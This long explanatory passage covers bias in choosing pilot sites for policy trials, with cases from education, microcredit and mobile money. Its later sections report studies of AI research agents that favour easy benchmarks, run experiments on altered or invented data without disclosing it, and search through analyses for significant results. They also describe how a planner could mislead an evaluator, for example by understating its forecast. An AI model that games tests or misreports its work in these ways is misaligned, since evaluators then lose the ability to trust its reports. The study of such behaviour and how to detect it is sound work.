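In the four-town example, Towns A to D had chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of taking part, and the estimate averaged 3.5 points when the true mean was 2. Reversing those chances, so that Town D is the most likely to take part, changes only the sign of the correlation, and the estimate then averages 0.5 points. If the scheme were worth its cost at any effect above 1 point, the evaluator would tend to reject it even though it deserved approval.

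To use the formula, someone needs to know the policy's effect in places that no study chose. Bell, Orr and colleagues (2012) describe a way round this problem in *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively*. Reading First was a federal programme to improve how schools teach reading. The team had data on it for every school district in a group of states, so they could estimate its effect across all of those districts and use the result as a benchmark. They then estimated its effect in only the districts that had joined evaluations of *other* education programmes. The difference between this estimate and the benchmark is the error that would have resulted from studying Reading First only in those districts.

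The published version, *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly* (Bell, Olsen and colleagues, 2016), used the districts from 11 evaluations. On average, Reading First's effect on pupils was 0.10 standard deviations lower in those districts than in the wider population. A test-score gain of that size would move a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 up about four places. Bell and colleagues call the bias substantial. If the programme's true effect in the wider population had been about that size, a study in these districts would on average have found no effect.

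Even a weak tendency can produce such a gap. If the effect of Reading First had a standard deviation of 0.20 across districts, and the districts' chances of being in a study had a standard deviation twice their average, a correlation of only −0.25 between the two would give a bias of −0.10 under the formula. Those inputs are hypothetical, but chances of joining do vary a great deal when most districts are never in a study and a few are in several.

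The comparison of averages cannot show why these districts responded less. Districts that join rigorous studies tend to be larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average, and any of these traits could affect how well a reading programme works. Or the districts, like Allcott's innovative organisations, may already have had other good programmes, which left less for a new one to add.

The 0.10 is also an average over 11 lists of districts, so the bias from any one list may run in the other direction. It applies only to Reading First, and the same districts might respond unusually well to other policies, including the ones the 11 evaluations recruited them to test.

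Charter schools, which receive public money but run independently of the local school authority, show how the bias could change direction. *Using the Results from Rigorous National Evaluations to Inform Local Education Policy* (Orr, Olsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial at 36 charter middle schools that had more applicants than places and admitted pupils by lottery. The trial found no significant effect on achievement overall, but the results were more favourable at schools with more low-income and low-achieving pupils. A trial that recruited mostly disadvantaged districts would therefore probably overstate the average effect of charter schools, even though a similar tilt towards disadvantaged districts made Reading First look less effective.

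### Microcredit: different lenders, similar effects

Microcredit means small loans to poor households, often to start or expand a business. Researchers usually need a lender as a partner to test it. Allcott compared the partners with other lenders in a database of 1,903 microfinance institutions in 115 countries. About 2 per cent of these institutions had taken part in randomised trials listed by three research networks.

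The partners differed significantly from the rest on six of eight traits. They were older, larger and more often run for profit. They also made smaller loans, employed fewer staff per borrower and spent less per borrower. They had a smaller share of loans at risk of default and more female borrowers, but chance could explain those two differences.

Allcott chose the eight traits because each might in theory change the effect of some trial, but some might increase it and others reduce it. Large, established lenders may carry out a new scheme better. But several of the partners' traits suggest that their borrowers default less often, so a trial of a way to reduce defaults would have less room to show a benefit, as with the drug in the better hospital. The partners also have few staff per borrower, so they might supervise the scheme less closely. Allcott calls the comparison suggestive but incomplete,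 because it does not include the effects of any policy at the lenders that stayed out.

The trial results give some indication of how much the choice of site could matter. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) analysed seven randomised trials together and found that access to microcredit was unlikely to transform household businesses or spending, and that its average effect might be negligible. The true effects differed only moderately between the trials, and about 60 per cent of the observed differences came from chance.

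Her method, a Bayesian hierarchical model, assumes that each trial has its own true effect and that these effects come from one common distribution. The model estimates the average and spread of that distribution while also estimating the seven effects. If a trial's result is noisy and the other trials agree with each other, the model moves the result towards their average. In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

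*adjusted effect = λ × average effect + (1 − λ) × effect measured in the trial*

*λ = (standard error)² ÷ [(standard error)² + (standard deviation of true effects)²]*

The weight λ is the share of the variation that chance would produce. If λ is 0.6 and the average gain is $20, a trial that measured a gain of $100 has an adjusted effect of 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $100, or $52. The seven measured results alone make the places look more different than they were.

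For the Opower letters, chance explained only about 13 per cent of the variation between sites. But the trials were so large that even modest true differences stood out, so the low figure does not by itself mean that sites matter more for letters than for loans. The bias depends on how much the true effects vary between sites, not on what share of the observed variation they explain.

Meager's finding of a moderate spread makes a very large bias less likely but does not rule one out. With only 2 per cent of lenders in trials, a correlation of 0.1 between joining a trial and the size of the effect would produce a gap of 0.7 standard deviations, by the formula used for the JTPA centres. The model's estimate of the spread also comes only from lenders that agreed to take part in trials. If effects were very different at lenders that would never agree, the data would not show it. Heckman and Smith's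 simulation of job-training centres had the same limitation.

### Why different traits need not mean different effects

A trait biases a pilot only if it changes the effect. For example, partner lenders could differ greatly in age from other lenders without this affecting what a loan does for a shopkeeper.

An earlier version of the analysis, Meager's (2015) *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, suggests which traits do matter. Meager separated households that had run a business before the lender arrived from those that had not. The first group made up 27 per cent of households and accounted for almost all the differences in effect between the trials. Meager also looked for links between the remaining differences and the traits of each trial, using a form of regression that keeps estimates small when there are many traits and few sites. The differences were strongly correlated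 with economic conditions but not with how the researchers had designed the trial. Seven trials are very few for such a comparison, so this finding is tentative.

If it is right, someone who wants to know whether microcredit would work in a new region should ask how many households there already run a business and what the local economy is like. Allcott's table covers lenders, so it includes neither, and it could show six significant differences out of eight while omitting the trait that matters most.

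Effects can also vary more between the places inside a trial than between trials. One of the randomised trials of microcredit took place in rural Morocco, where the lender Al Amana expanded in 2006. As Bouyamourn describes it, the trial covered 162 villages in 81 matched pairs, and one village in each pair received a branch. Profits from self-employment rose by an average of 2,006 dirhams, or about 22 per cent, but the effect varied from village to village. Only 13 per cent of households in the villages with a branch took a loan. If the whole gain went to borrowers, each gained about 15,400 dirhams, and a village where twice as many households borrowed would have twice the average gain.

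Bouyamourn uses the trial to model what happens if the choice of sites favours villages with better market prospects. This is a realistic concern when a planner works with a single lender. The planner could send the pilot to the villages where loans are most likely to pay off, even though it couldn't change how typical the lender is. Evidence that results hold up across seven trials would not protect an evaluator against this, because each trial's result is an average over many villages.

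### When to expect each kind of bias

In the formula, the sign of the bias depends on whether the sites more likely to join are those where the policy has a larger effect. The cases suggest conditions that make this likely and others that reverse the relationship.

| What links joining to the effect | Likely bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A trial needs skilled sites, and the policy needs the same skill | Positive | Neck-artery surgery |
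| Sites join because they know or expect that the policy works there | Positive | Managers in Ahlin's model |
| Sites that join already have good programmes of the same kind | Negative | A possible reason for the weak results in study districts |
| Sites that join have less of the problem that the policy addresses | Negative | A scheme against defaults at lenders with few defaults |
| Reasons for joining have nothing to do with the effect | None on average | Job-training centres that disliked the lottery, if this was unrelated to how well they trained people |
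| The policy works about equally well everywhere | Little or none | Closer to microcredit than to surgery |

A well-run charity may both deliver a new programme better than a government office would and need it less. *The fiscal cost of weak governance*, a study of teacher absence in India, cites evidence that good results from charity-run programmes may not recur when governments run them. In that case, the charities' greater skill probably affected the results more than their lesser need did. Need might well matter more for a policy that takes little skill to deliver, such as a cash payment.

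The negative cases offer limited reassurance about an AI planner, because in none of them did anyone choose sites by forecasting where the policy would do best. A planner that does so, and forecasts with any skill, makes the correlation positive. The bias would then be negative only if another cause outweighed the planner's choice, or if the planner had a reason to produce a poor result. It might have such a reason if it had to test a rival policy alongside its own. It could pilot the rival policy in sites where that policy was likely to fail, and each trial would still be sound within its own sites.

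### What a table of site traits can reveal

Reports on trials often include a table that compares the pilot sites with the target population. Orr and colleagues set out why such a table is not enough. The bias in applying a result to another place depends on how far the places differ on a trait and on how strongly that trait changes the effect. For one trait, if the relationship is a straight line:

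*bias = difference in the trait (pilot sites − target) × change in effect per unit of the trait*

The table shows how the pilot schools differ from the target population, but not whether that difference biases the estimated effect, or in which direction. Suppose it shows that 60 per cent of pupils in the pilot schools are from low-income families, compared with 40 per cent in the target population. If the policy's effect rises by 0.02 standard deviations for every 10 percentage points of low-income pupils, the pilot overstates the average effect by 0.04 standard deviations. If the effect falls at the same rate, the pilot understates it by the same amount. If the effect doesn't vary with income, there is no bias.

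The second factor has to come from evidence about effects, which trials do not always supply. Besides the charter schools, Orr and colleagues describe a trial of classroom technology with 9,424 pupils in 132 schools. In most grades, the study found no significant link between the effect and any trait that might have changed it. Either the traits mattered little or the trial could not detect their influence. A later analysis of a national trial of Head Start, a programme for young children, found larger effects at centres with full-day service and frequent home visits. Those features describe how each centre delivers the programme, so a table of local incomes and populations would omit them.

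If a trial reports separate results for different kinds of site, an evaluator can use the result for the group most like the target. This usually reduces the bias but relies on fewer people, so the estimate is noisier. Orr and colleagues judge the trade-off by adding the squared bias to the squared standard error. Suppose the overall result has a bias of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.03, while the result for the closest group has a bias of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.09. The totals are 0.0109 and 0.0085, so the group result is slightly better. If its standard error were 0.12, its total would be 0.0148 and the overall result would be better.

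Large differences in the table are therefore a reason to check whether those traits change the effect, and in which direction, but they do not prove bias. Matching on known traits is still worth doing, even though a close match does not rule out bias. The research described by the Institute of Education Sciences found that matching, like random selection, led to less bias than purposive selection.

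But a planner can choose a biased pilot that still produces a balanced table. Suppose Towns A and C are rich and Towns B and D are poor. A pilot in A and B has one rich town and one poor town, the same mix as all four, so reweighting by wealth would change nothing. The pilot still finds an effect of 5 points when the true mean is 2. A planner that could forecast effects from details missing from the table could easily find such a pair among hundreds of towns. The evaluator would need to know how the planner had picked the towns, because a lottery could have produced the same table.

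## Mobile money in South Asia: choosing sites for what they teach

Choosing sites at random stops a planner from favouring its own policy, but it also ignores what the planner knows about which results would be most useful. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for using that knowledge. In its simulations of a training programme in South Asia, well-chosen sites are worth far more than random ones, but choosing the sites where the programme is expected to work best can be worse than running no trial at all.

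The programme teaches people to use mobile money, a way of sending cash by phone. Many rural families depend on money from a relative who works in a city. Between 2014 and 2016, Lee, Morduch and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 813 pairs, each made up of a migrant in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, and their family in Gaibandha district. Half the pairs received training in bKash, a mobile money service. The training increased the money that migrants sent home and reduced rural poverty.

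Gaibandha was a promising place to start. It is poor, so a little extra money makes a large difference. It is also far from Dhaka, so carrying cash home is expensive, while a mobile transfer costs the same at any distance. Gechter and colleagues, several of whom ran the first trial, acknowledge that Gaibandha was chosen partly because it was promising.

They then had funding for new trials at two sites each in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, with 2,000 households per site. Each site was a migration corridor, which pairs a home district with the district where its migrants work. Bangladesh had 41 candidate corridors and India had 740. They wanted to decide, for every corridor, whether to offer the training there.

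### From one corridor to all the others

The method starts with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about the effect in every corridor before the new trials. The planner chooses the corridors to test, updates the beliefs with the results and decides separately for each corridor. The score is the total welfare that follows:

*welfare = sum over all corridors of T × (τ − cost)*

Here τ (tau) is the true site effect, and T is 1 if the corridor gets the training and 0 if not. If everyone in a family of four can spend 1 per cent more, the effect is about 0.04. The cost in Bangladesh is 0.183 in the same units, so the benefit matches the cost if the training raises such a family's spending by nearly 5 per cent.

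A trial in one corridor helps with decisions in another only if the prior links their effects. After a trial in corridor 1, the forecast for corridor 2 becomes:

*new forecast = μ₂ + [σ₁₂ ÷ (σ₁² + σₑ²)] × (result in corridor 1 − μ₁)*

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the effects that the prior predicts in corridors 1 and 2. The prior variance of the effect in corridor 1 is σ₁², the prior covariance of the two effects is σ₁₂, and the standard error of the trial is σₑ.

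Suppose the prior predicts an effect of 0.15 in both corridors, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a trial in corridor 1 finds an effect of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.05. If the beliefs about the two corridors have a correlation of 0.8, the forecast for corridor 2 rises by 0.064 to 0.214. That is above the cost of 0.183, so corridor 2 should get the training. If the correlation is 0.2, the forecast rises only to 0.166, which is below the cost, so corridor 2 should not get the training.

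Gechter and colleagues derive these links in two ways. First, they assume that corridors of similar length and with similar incomes at home have similar effects. Second, they use an economic model of how migrants decide how much to work, spend and send home. They fit the model to the data from Gaibandha, then apply it to the wages, incomes, prices and family sizes in each corridor. For their preferred prior, they take the predicted effects from the model and weight the two sets of links equally, in case the model is wrong.

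To score a possible pair of sites, a computer draws 10,000 sets of true effects and trial results from the prior. For each set, it makes the best decision for every corridor given the trial results, then averages the welfare across all the sets. It repeats this for every permitted pair (619 in Bangladesh).

### Typical places with an uncertain answer

| Average welfare per migrant | Best pair of sites | Worst pair of sites |
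|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Pakistan | 0.111 | 0.103 |
| India | 0.209 | 0.197 |
| Pakistan, uncertain corridors only | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| India, uncertain corridors only | 0.101 | 0.076 |

In Bangladesh, the best pair achieves more than seven times the welfare of the worst. The choice seems to matter much less in Pakistan and India, but in many corridors there, the training is very likely to be worthwhile, or very likely not to be, whatever a new trial finds. The last two rows exclude those corridors and count only the ones where the prior probability that the effect exceeds the cost is between 25 and 75 per cent, as it is in every corridor in Bangladesh. Among these, the best pair achieves 41 per cent more welfare than the worst in Pakistan and 33 per cent more in India.

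The best sites tend to resemble many others. If Bangladesh could have only one new trial, the best corridor would be Dhaka–Noakhali, which is nearer the middle of the range than Dhaka–Gaibandha. The worst pairs are made up of unusual places. In India, many of these pairs include big-city families with the highest incomes of all the candidates, so planners would learn little there about poorer districts.

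With a fixed budget, adding too many sites lowers expected welfare. Each new site adds fixed costs, so the budget covers fewer households and every result becomes noisier. Expected welfare starts to fall with the fifth or sixth site in Bangladesh and with the third in Pakistan.

### How much of the advantage comes from the decision rule

Gechter and colleagues compare their method with a simpler procedure based on Allcott's advice to choose sites at random. The procedure averages the results from those sites and recommends the training everywhere if the average exceeds the cost, and nowhere otherwise. A trial at one random site adds almost nothing to welfare, and the procedure still does much worse than the best choice when it uses more sites.

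The same all-or-nothing rule does the most damage when the planner tests the corridors with the highest predicted effects. In Bangladesh, expected welfare is negative with one or two such sites, because the trials tend to succeed and the planner then extends the training to every corridor, including those where it costs more than it is worth.

But the comparison with random sites changes both how the sites are chosen and how the adoption decision is made. The optimised sites are paired with a separate decision for each corridor, and the random sites with one decision for all of them. The four towns from earlier, where the scheme had to achieve 3 points to be worth its cost, show how much the decision rule can matter. Adopting the scheme only in Towns A and B, with effects of 6 and 4, would gain an average of 1 point per town across all four, while adopting it everywhere would lose 1 point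 per town. Under the all-or-nothing rule, even an evaluator who knew the true mean of 2 could do no better than reject the scheme and gain nothing. With one town drawn at random, the rule loses half a point per town on average, because half the time the draw picks A or B and the scheme goes ahead everywhere.

The scores for single corridors in Bangladesh give a rough idea of how a random site would do with the better decision rule. The best corridor scores 0.024 and the worst 0.001. The five best score at least 0.023 each, the five worst score 0.004 or less, and the other 31 must lie in between. A corridor drawn by lot would therefore score between about 0.006 and 0.020 on average, or 25 to 85 per cent of the best score. So drawing lots loses 15 to 75 per cent of the welfare that the best site offers, and using the cruder rule loses at least a further 25 per cent.

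All these scores also assume that the prior is right, and the same prior picks the sites, so the optimised choice has to score best. Gechter and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing sites with one mix of the two kinds of link and scoring them with another. Sites chosen with a mixture did well across a wide range of scoring mixes. Sites chosen with the economic model alone did worse than sites chosen by similarity alone, unless the scoring prior gave the model a weight of more than 0.8 in Bangladesh, 0.6 in Pakistan or 0.85 in India.

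That test cannot show whether the model predicts effects in real corridors. The first trial ran in a single corridor, so the researchers had no evidence on, for example, how the effect changes with the number of mobile-money agents nearby, and had to assume that relationship. Allcott had data from ten Opower sites, and his predictions for the later sites still did not correlate with the savings there.

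### Keeping every site close to a tested one

*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing sites without forecasting the policy's effects, net of its cost. The method needs only a limit, C, for each pair of sites, on how far apart their effects could be. It then picks the sites that minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the welfare an evaluator loses by deciding without knowing the true effects.

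Suppose the trial nearest to an untested site finds a net effect of zero. The true effect at the untested site could be anything from −C to +C. Adopting the policy there could lose C, and rejecting it could forgo a gain of C. Giving the policy to a random half of the people limits the regret to C/2 either way. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, across all sites:

*worst-case regret = ½ × average C between each site and its nearest tested site*

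The result holds if the limits are consistent with one another and each is larger than about 1.25 times the biggest standard error among the trials. If the sites were more alike than that, pooling the trials would be better because it would reduce the noise.

Finding the sites that minimise this average is called the k-median problem, where k is the number of sites to test. Planners of shops or warehouses face the same problem when they want every customer to be near one.

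In a hypothetical example, five corridors, V, W, X, Y and Z, are 50, 100, 150, 350 and 400 km long. The policy's effects in two corridors can differ by up to 1 point for every 50 km difference in their lengths. They can differ by another point because the policy may work differently in a trial than in normal use, even in the same corridor.

| Corridor tested | C to V | C to W | C to X | C to Y | C to Z | Total | Worst-case regret |
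|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 2.1 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 1.8 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 2.1 |
| Z | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 2.4 |

The regret in the last column is half the total divided by five. With one trial, the best choice is X, the corridor of middle length. With two, the best choice is W and either Y or Z, one short corridor and one long one, which lowers the regret to 0.8. If the training works best over long distances, a planner that wants an impressive result from a single trial would pick Z, the worst choice in the table.

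Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the method to the same 41 corridors in Bangladesh, using 13 traits to measure how much the corridors differ. For a single trial, the method selects Dhaka–Pabna, and for two it adds Dhaka–Pirojpur. The pair that Gechter and colleagues prefer, Dhaka–Magura and Dhaka–Noakhali, ranks only 455th out of 820 on this measure, so a randomly chosen pair would rank higher more than half the time. Dhaka–Noakhali falls outside the middle half of the corridors on 10 of the 13 traits.

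The two methods give different answers because they measure similarity differently. Gechter and colleagues let their economic model influence which differences matter, while this application of the k-median method gives each trait equal weight. Montiel Olea and colleagues accept that no weighting of the traits is obviously best and that the answer depends on which one is used. A planner could therefore make a favoured site look central by choosing the traits or their weights, even though the method uses no forecast of effects.

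They also call the lack of lotteries in their main result an important limitation. Whether a lottery would help depends on what "worst case" means. If the effects can be as bad as possible for whichever site is drawn, a lottery only averages the regrets of good and bad choices. In the example, drawing one of the five corridors with equal odds gives a regret of about 2.0, compared with 1.7 for X.

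If the effects are fixed before the draw, no single set of effects can be the worst for every site, and a lottery may do better than a non-random choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues construct a two-site case, designed to favour lotteries, in which a non-random choice has a worst-case regret 60 per cent above the minimum. Real effects do not change in response to a draw, which is a reason to prefer this second view, but the researchers think the first may feel natural in practice. A related study by Aradillas Fernández and colleagues found that in Bangladesh the most representative corridor may be close to the best choice even when lotteries are allowed. The lotteries that did well there gave the corridors far from equal odds.

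### Guarding against a named difference

Unlike the k-median method, which protects against differences in every direction, Bouyamourn's method guards only against differences in a direction named in advance, such as use in poorer places than those available for trials. It measures how far the traits of the chosen sites would have to move, on average, to match a possible target population. A computer finds the target population of the named kind that the current sites match worst, then chooses new sites that better match all such populations found so far. It repeats these two steps until the choice stops improving.

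Bouyamourn tested the method with data from two real trials. The Tennessee trial of smaller classes covered 75 schools, and each method chose sites from 40 of them. He altered the traits of the other 35 to make them more disadvantaged, then used them to represent the places where the policy would later be applied. In the Morocco microcredit trial, each method chose six pairs of villages, and he gave more weight to villages with poor market prospects when calculating the true effect.

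| Average error | Classes, no shift | Classes, large shift | Microcredit, no shift | Microcredit, large shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding against the named direction | 0.40 | 2.21 | 82 | 1,660 |
| k-median | 0.37 | 6.95 | 84 | 3,611 |
| Stratified random draw | 2.58 | 4.15 | 1,239 | 4,538 |
| Plain random draw | 1.63 | 7.30 | 1,332 | 3,716 |

The errors are in test-score points for the classes and in dirhams of yearly profit for microcredit. A large shift is two standard deviations.

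In the microcredit test, both optimised methods were far more accurate than either kind of lottery when the target population matched the candidate sites. This is better evidence for optimised choice than the mobile-money simulations, because the effects came from real trials and not from the model that chose the sites. But the optimised methods' figures come from a single choice of six pairs, so luck may have helped. The stratified draw did worse than a plain one in two of the four columns. Every method gave the chosen pairs equal weight, which can bias a stratified draw if the groups differ in size.

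With a large shift, the k-median method lost most of its advantage over a plain random draw, while the method that guarded against the shift made the smallest errors. But Bouyamourn's tests assumed that the true direction of the shift was known, which he calls unrealistic, and he has yet to test the method with a wrong direction. The protection also wasn't always enough. In the microcredit test, with a shift of one standard deviation, the method's error was 2,181 dirhams, more than the average gain that the original trial had found.

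### The same forecast can pick flattering sites

A planner with a sound model and the same aims as the evaluator can choose better trial sites than a lottery would. But the model that identifies informative sites also predicts the policy's effect at every site. A planner that wants its policy approved only has to run the trial at the sites with the largest predicted effects.

How much this would mislead depends partly on the evaluator. In the simulations for Bangladesh, testing the corridors with the highest predicted effects did much less harm when the policymaker knew why they had been chosen and used the full model to interpret the results. Under the updating formula, a trial changes the forecasts for other corridors only if its result is better or worse than predicted. If the predictions are made honestly, these differences average zero, so choosing a promising site does not raise the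 other forecasts on average. However, Gechter and colleagues cite a study in which Brazilian municipal officials cared about an experiment's sample size but not its location.

A planner can mislead even an evaluator who uses the model correctly by understating how well it expects the policy to do in its chosen site. Suppose the planner privately expects an effect of 0.25 in corridor 1 but tells the evaluator to expect 0.15, the prior's prediction in the earlier example. The trial will then beat the stated prediction by 0.10 on average. If the correlation is 0.8, the forecast for corridor 2 will rise to 0.214 and the evaluator will approve the training there, even though the planner expected this result.

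A planner can also pick a site to avoid changing anyone's mind. A trial in the Dhaka–Bhola corridor scores 0.001, compared with 0.024 for Dhaka–Noakhali, because its result would alter few decisions elsewhere. That would suit a planner whose evaluator already leans toward the planner's policy.

Requiring the planner to choose the site with the best published score would rule out Dhaka–Bhola, but the planner could still choose among ties. The four best pairs in Bangladesh all score 0.030 and the fifth scores 0.029, while the five best in Pakistan all score 0.111. In the five-corridor example, W with Y and W with Z are equally good. A planner that expects the largest effect in the longest corridor could choose W and Z, and its score would be as good as an honest planner's.

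## AI systems that pick their own tests and forecast trial results

An AI planner would choose flattering pilot sites only if it tended to favour tests that suit its policy and could partly predict where the policy would do well. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI systems that chose test problems for a new algorithm, decided which result of a data analysis to report, or forecast the effects of trials that people had designed. None of these studies had an AI system choose pilot towns for a public policy, so applying their findings to a planner is partly guesswork.

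### Choosing benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a standard set of problems on which researchers compare AI systems. Researchers usually test a new method on a few of the many benchmarks available, much as a ministry tries a policy in a few towns. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studies how two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose benchmarks. Both systems use language models to plan a study, run the experiments and write the paper.

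Luo and colleagues built 20 benchmarks for an invented task, so that the systems could not know them from the internet. The benchmarks ranged from easy to extremely hard, and each system had to pick four. The systems saw the benchmarks in shuffled order, each with only a random five-letter name and the best score so far, which was higher for easier benchmarks.

Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82 per cent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 80 per cent when the researchers left out the scores. Because the researchers had shuffled the list, its selection was almost random. The same habit would be more harmful if whoever wrote the list had put favourable benchmarks at the top.

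When The AI Scientist v2 had the scores, 47 per cent of the benchmarks it chose were from the easiest fifth, up from 18 per cent without the scores, which is close to what chance would give.

This is a preference for easy tests, which do not always flatter the method being tested. If earlier methods already score 95 per cent, a new method can add at most 5 points. Similarly, a planner that piloted a job scheme in towns where most people already had work might well make the scheme look worse. The AI Scientist v2 chose tests by a visible sign of success, and the experiment gave it no forecast of how much its own method would add.

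Both systems also sometimes changed the test without disclosing it. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20 or 30 per cent of the test problems, which should have limited scores to about 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. In those runs and two others, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished papers did not always mention this. A planner would do something similar if it ran the pilot in different towns from those in the approved plan.

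### Choosing which result to report

Both systems try several versions of a study and score them automatically to decide which to pursue. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five versions each. In every project, the version that did best during development also did best on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for a final check. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test results, so that the best version in development had the worst test result, and let the systems choose again.

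| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original results | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

When a final check is used to choose between versions, its result overstates how well the chosen version will do on new data, even though it is reasonable to prefer a version that passes. A planner that ran ten pilots and put forward the best one would make the same error, even if it couldn't forecast results.

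Neither system seemed to choose measures of success to make its results look better. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid measures, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which came first in its instructions. When one of them was listed first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the other measure was more favourable.

Both systems date from 2025 and used older language models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested newer coding agents, language models that can write and run programs. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, with 2,000 participants at four sites. The agents could choose among nine outcomes, each recorded after 6 and 12 months, and could also restrict the sample or change the statistical model. The researchers asked them for "one compelling,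 defensible finding".

A test fixed in advance would give a significant result in about 5 per cent of such trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 per cent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 per cent. Checking all 18 outcomes and reporting the best would produce a significant result in about 60 per cent of trials if the outcomes were unrelated, and in fewer if they were related. That alone could explain Opus's figure, but Luna must also have searched through different groups of people or statistical models.

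Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief stated in an agent's instructions could sway its conclusion, even when the agent wasn't asked for a striking one. They gave agents the same survey data on immigration and support for welfare, but varied whether the instructions stated a belief for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions, and the gap between them was 72 per cent of the gap among human research teams who had analysed the same data. The results of the two groups of agents barely differed in the first round. They diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report.

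But this effect may already be out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same period, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. They then asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding for a pro-immigration think tank. It reported that immigration goes with *lower* support for helping the unemployed, because that was the clearest of the results it had tried, even though the client would not welcome it. A planner with the same habit might pick towns where its policy does clear harm as readily as towns where it does clear good, unless its instructions reward only success.

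*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a test in which two AI agents were told to select the defensible result that best fit the hypothesis. The instruction barely changed either agent's estimates, but one agent changed its verdict on the hypothesis. An evaluator should therefore look at a planner's estimates as well as its conclusions.

The same model can also behave differently from one task to the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported significant effects in 74 per cent of the trials where there was no effect, but showed no sign of favouring significant results on data from a well-known study of minimum wages. In one run on that data, it wrote that picking the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. The model sometimes recognised the study, but behaved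 much the same when the researchers disguised the data.

### Detecting the choice afterwards

Luo and colleagues asked a language model to audit papers written by the two research systems. Half of the papers had a known flaw. With only the paper, the model was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. With the program code and the logs of the system's actions, it was right 74 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues also found that readers can learn little from a finished report, since 86 per cent of their agents' reports passed a review for major errors.

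Even with the logs, the auditor raised many false alarms. When checking for poorly chosen benchmarks, it caught 87 per cent of flawed projects but also flagged 42 per cent of sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, it would flag 87 flawed projects and 378 sound ones out of every 1,000, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

The logs may not be available either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them were disclosed for 67 per cent.

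Gunsilius and colleagues propose a check that relies on running the agent again. After the agent has reported a result, they give it many random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so more often when that analysis looks favourable, the original p-value was too small. The correction is:

*corrected p = p × a₁ ÷ [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]*

Here a₁ is how often the agent repeats its choice on subsamples where the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and a₀ is how often it does so on the others. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.025 and repeated its choice in 12.6 per cent of the favourable subsamples and 7.2 per cent of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.043, but it would have stayed at 0.025 if the two rates had been equal.

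In the simulated trials, the corrected test cut Luna's false findings from 98 per cent to 5.1 per cent, but it missed many real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in half the trials, compared with 79 per cent for a test fixed in advance. The correction took up to 640 reruns per result. In 19 of 99 trials, the agent never chose its original analysis again.

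An evaluator could adapt the idea to sites by swapping two towns' records, rerunning the planner and checking whether its choice moves to the town that now has the better prospects. The altered records would have to be convincing, because in early experiments agents noticed when a description did not match the reduced data and spent time trying to reconcile the two.

### Developers who publish their best score

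People also choose among test results, and AI developers have done so with their own models. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a ranking (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a handful of companies could test several private versions of a model and withdraw scores they did not want. It counts 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

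If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so the top scorer is probably one of the better ones. Its score will still tend to be too high, and readers cannot allow for this unless they know how many versions the company tried.

The equivalent for a policy would be to run pilots in many towns and publish only the successes. This requires no forecasting. A public register of all pilots would expose it, but would not expose a planner that ran only two pilots, in the two towns with the best forecasts.

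### How well AI systems forecast trial results

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked for numerical forecasts of the effects. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its average error was 0.098, compared with 0.122 from predicting the average effect in the other papers.

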